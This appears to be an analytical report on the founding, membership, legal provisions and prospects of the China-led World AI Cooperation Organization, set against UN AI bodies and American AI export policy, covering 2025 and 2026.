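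Critics have focused on China's aims. Lingua Sinica, which follows Chinese media and political language, warns that "friendship" in party diplomacy usually implies accommodating China's core interests. American, British and French diplomats attended the Group's launch, which suggests that attending carried no such obligation, though a poor country hoping for aid may feel more pressure. SESEC asks whether cooperation with countries that have little technology of their own will lead to the adoption of Chinese-led standards. The standards lecture in the 2026 course makes this a reasonable concern, but one lecture is weak evidence, and SESEC leaves the question open.

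The UN's effort has also moved slowly. In July 2026, two years after resolution 78/311, Secretary-General António Guterres said that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported capacity-building network. He had not yet presented his recommendations for a global AI fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

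## How was the World AI Cooperation Organization founded, and what can it do?

The treaty creating the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) was signed less than a year after the organization was proposed in a speech. By November 2026 WAICO had 38 founding members and Shanghai as its headquarters city, but it had not begun normal work. Its stated aims are broad, and how useful it is to poorer countries will depend mostly on money and rules that its founders have barely discussed in public.

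### From proposal to ratification

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, three months after the Politburo session, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). He was opening the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, and the conference issued a thirteen-point plan for governing AI globally the same day. The translation in Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes the phrase "can also be an international public good", which keeps the cautious "can be" that Xi had used in April.

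Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said the new body would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, as Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China* reported. Xi then promoted the idea at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025. By June 2026, China was speeding up its preparations and inviting all parties to take part, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

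Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. *WAICO emerges* (Hárs, 2026) describes the signatories as heads of state and government, but those named in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) are less senior. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, a deputy prime minister for Pakistan, and the deputy head of the presidential office for Russia.

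Xi spoke at the opening of WAIC the next day and said that AI should be a symphony, not one country's solo. He repeated much of the international passage from the April 2025 readout. He also made points that were not in the readout, calling for open-source AI and a real role for the UN, warning against creating "new historical injustices", and objecting to countries that stretch the idea of national security to cover AI.

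In April 2025, Xi applied the term "international public good" to AI itself. In July 2026, he instead described China as a provider of international public goods in AI. His examples were proposals and institutions rather than technology, namely China's 2023 Initiative, the 2024 UN resolution, China's later action plans and WAICO.

Xi made three pledges with numbers or named partners:

- 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years.
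- AI application centres with six regional groups: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Arab League, the African Union, the Latin American and Caribbean group CELAC, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.
- "Mazu", a Chinese system for AI-assisted weather warnings that shares its name with a sea goddess, in 30 countries.

Xi announced these pledges as China's own, not as WAICO programmes. The six groups include many countries outside WAICO, such as Egypt and India, so countries apparently do not need to join to benefit. His speech included no budget for any of the pledges.

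Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, mostly through their ambassadors in Beijing, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That brought the total to 37. ChinaTechNews' *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reported a total of 38 on 19 August. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun gave the same number in November but did not name the countries, and it remains unclear which country was the 38th.

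China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported. Three days later, Guo said China was the first country to ratify it and presented this as proof of China's commitment to getting the organisation started.

### What the founding agreement provides

The agreement establishes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The foreign ministry's summary also includes the principle of "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", a slogan Chinese diplomats have long used for the Belt and Road Initiative.

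A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. According to SESEC, the Council can set up working groups and other subsidiary bodies, and can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. A government that wanted to follow the work without joining, such as India's, could therefore ask to become an observer.

SESEC lists three priorities for the organisation. The first is building capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges. The second is matching supply with demand, which would mean connecting a country that wants AI for its hospitals or farms with organisations that can provide it. The third is supporting the UN, including the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement among its members on digital cooperation.

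The second priority makes WAICO partly a trade promotion body. Matching buyers with suppliers could be very useful to a health ministry that doesn't know which products exist. It would also bring customers to the suppliers, and China has by far the largest AI industry among the members.

Another account of the agreement puts more weight on rules. The Regional Commonwealth in the field of Communications (RCC), a group of telecoms authorities from post-Soviet countries, says in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) that WAICO's main functions are harmonising technical standards, making systems work together, and supporting open source. This is closer to what Ma said in 2025, that guidelines would come first. The two lists are compatible, but it matters which functions get the staff and money.

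None of these accounts describes the voting rules, the members' financial contributions or any power to bind members. China could be outvoted if each country has one vote and a majority decides, whereas a consensus rule would let any member, including China, block a decision. If China pays for most of the Secretariat, it will have influence under either system. Countries usually keep control over their domestic law when they join an organisation for cooperation, so a Council decision on, say, model testing would probably be a recommendation unless the agreement expressly makes it binding.

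The agreement had almost certainly not entered into force by early November. Signing such a treaty normally signals an intention to join, and a country is fully bound only once it and enough others have ratified. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), an earlier Chinese initiative, needed ratification by ten signatories holding at least half of its capital, which took about six months. WAICO had its first ratification on 6 November, and on 9 November Guo was still talking about preparations and moving towards actual operation, according to Xinhua.

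WAICO also does not appear to have a leader. SESEC wrote after the July signings that the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance, and Guo did not name a head in November. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan has already offered to host a regional office for Central Asia, according to Caixin Global.

### Who joined and who stayed away

The table uses SESEC's list and its regions, which put Russia in Asia.

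| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 16 |
| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Congo (Brazzaville), Zambia, Mozambique, South Africa, Lesotho | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania | 13 |
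| Latin America and Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 5 |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia | 3 |

SESEC cites a Chinese science exchange centre's estimate that these 37 countries have nearly half of the world's land and people. The population share is lower by ordinary figures, at about 3.3 billion people, or two-fifths of the world, and 1.4 billion of them live in China.

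WAICO's support is strongest near China. Four of the five Central Asian states signed, as did seven of ASEAN's eleven members. Thailand, Singapore and the Philippines are not among the signatories, although Thailand's prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference. Brazil is the only Latin American member with a large economy and broad ties to both China and the West. Some members, including Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, are under American sanctions and have few other ways to get advanced AI. But Kenya, Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil all work closely with American technology companies, so WAICO is not a group of Washington's opponents.

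Many more countries have supported China's AI diplomacy when it committed them to less. Nearly four times as many countries sponsored its 2024 UN resolution as have signed the WAICO agreement. The 2026 conference drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Nigeria, which sponsored the original draft of the resolution, and Egypt, whose diplomat praised China's workshops, are not among the 37 signatories. They may just be slower, since ministries often need months to approve a treaty.

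No G7 or European Union country has signed, and their governments do not appear to have given public reasons. Britain, France, Germany and Italy were all founding members of the AIIB, so a general refusal to join Chinese-led organisations would not explain their absence. But they joined the bank in 2015, before relations with China worsened, and it offered its members shares and contracts. WAICO has less to offer a country that already has AI companies and its own regulators.

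India was also a founding member of the AIIB but has not joined WAICO. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an Indian opinion article, suggests security concerns and geopolitical alignment as possible reasons, but does not attribute them to the government. The article warns that India could become isolated, since many of its BRICS partners joined and India was due to host the group's next summit. Seven of the ten countries usually counted as full BRICS members have signed, while India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates have not. India could also lose by joining, because it presents itself as a voice for the Global South on AI and would have to share that role with China.

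### WAICO, the UN's new bodies and the American approach

The UN was creating two AI institutions at the same time. The General Assembly set their terms in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, a month after Li's proposal. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve as individuals and summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments and others discuss policy.

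| | WAICO | UN Scientific Panel | UN Global Dialogue | American AI exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Treaty | UN resolution | UN resolution | White House policy |
| Participants | 38 signatories; open to other states | 40 experts | All UN members, with companies and civil society | Allies and other approved buyers |
| Main work | Training, matching, standards | Summaries of research | Discussion | Sales of chips, models and software |
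| Can it provide AI tools? | Yes, if members pay | No | No | Yes, commercially |

WAICO is made up of governments, so it has little in common with the Scientific Panel, which needs independence from governments to be credible. It overlaps more with the Dialogue, because both give states a place to talk about rules, and the Dialogue already includes every country WAICO would like to attract. In theory the three could work in sequence. The Panel would establish what is known about a risk, the Dialogue would discuss what to do, and WAICO would help its members do it.

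The United States has taken a different approach. The White House published its AI action plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025, three days before Li spoke in Shanghai. The plan calls for exporting American AI as a complete package, from chips to applications, to countries willing to join an American alliance, and for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts at "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the Scientific Panel's members.

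China's supporters describe this as a choice between two models. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises an analysis by a Chinese institute that contrasts China's "non-discriminatory" open-source sharing with American export controls and small exclusive groups. The contrast has some basis, since the United States restricts who may buy its best chips. But the institute leaves out China's own interests, such as its companies' desire for foreign customers, and the American plan also encourages open-weight models. The same analysis lists areas where the two countries could still cooperate, including the risk of AI helping people make biological weapons, and training in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America.

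Most countries would probably rather not choose between camps. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both WAICO and the Global Partnership on AI, which is linked to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). SESEC regards WAICO as the partnership's counterpart for developing countries. But ChinaTechNews reported in August 2026 that American officials were drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. The United States does not appear to have published such a letter. If it sent one and backed it with limits on chip sales, membership could become much riskier for countries such as Malaysia, which hosts many data centres that use American chips.

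### Does WAICO spread Chinese standards?

Several outside commentators see WAICO mainly as a bid for influence over rules. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, places it in a Cold War-like rivalry between the United States and China, in which the two compete partly to set global norms. Bhadauria (2026), a retired Indian general, warns in *China's new AI Club* that WAICO could deepen the divide between Chinese and Western approaches to governance. SESEC has a more specific concern, that members with little technology of their own may end up adopting Chinese-led standards.

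In a position paper for a UN meeting in July 2026, quoted by ChinaTechNews, China affirmed that all countries may "independently choose their paths" in digital technology. WAICO's founders say it is open to any state. If so, Western governments could join and argue for other standards from inside.

Neither point fully resolves SESEC's concern. A ministry with three AI specialists may be free to write its own test for medical software, but it will probably copy an existing one, and WAICO's will be readily available. Members could also take a shared position to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where each national body has one vote. Still, copying a standard can be sensible, because it saves money and lets products from different suppliers work together. The danger is greater if a standard favours Chinese products so much that a country can't easily switch later. WAICO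 has not yet issued any standards that could be checked for this.

### Does it duplicate the UN?

WAICO is outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global. This departs from China's earlier position that states should discuss a new AI institution within the UN. WAICO's capacity-building work also overlaps with the UN's planned network of training centres and proposed AI fund.

Chinese officials reply that WAICO supports the UN, and Guterres gave them some backing. At the launch, he called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also praised China's open-source models, Caixin Global reported, and called for affordable computing power and mutually recognised standards for testing models.

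His presence made it harder to portray WAICO as a rival to the UN. But his best-known line from the event, "Every nation needs a seat at the table", suits the UN better than WAICO, since the UN has 193 members and WAICO has 38. He also used the speech to promote the UN's own network and fund.

The stronger argument for a separate body is that a smaller group can start sooner. The UN has no money for large AI training programmes, and any plan that needs American agreement is likely to stall while Washington opposes global governance. But poor countries with few diplomats will have another set of meetings to attend, and donors may give WAICO money that would otherwise have gone to the UN.

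### Does it have the power and money to help?

At the Shanghai conference, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for practical results, such as wider access to advanced models and computing power. This would cost far more than the short courses China has mostly provided so far.

The Chinese institute that PolicyCN summarises describes a dedicated WAICO fund for training and computing infrastructure. The official accounts of the agreement and Xi's speech do not mention this fund, so it may be a proposal or an expectation. For comparison, the AIIB began with authorised capital of $100 billion, and its founding agreement set out how much each member would contribute.

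WAICO's weak legal powers are less of a problem for helping countries use AI than for limiting dangerous AI. An organisation can train engineers, share models and pay for computers without the right to give governments orders, and many countries joined partly because WAICO promises to respect their sovereignty. WAICO's aims also include safety, but most of the companies that build the most capable models are in the United States, where neither a recommendation nor a binding decision by its Council would have any legal force.
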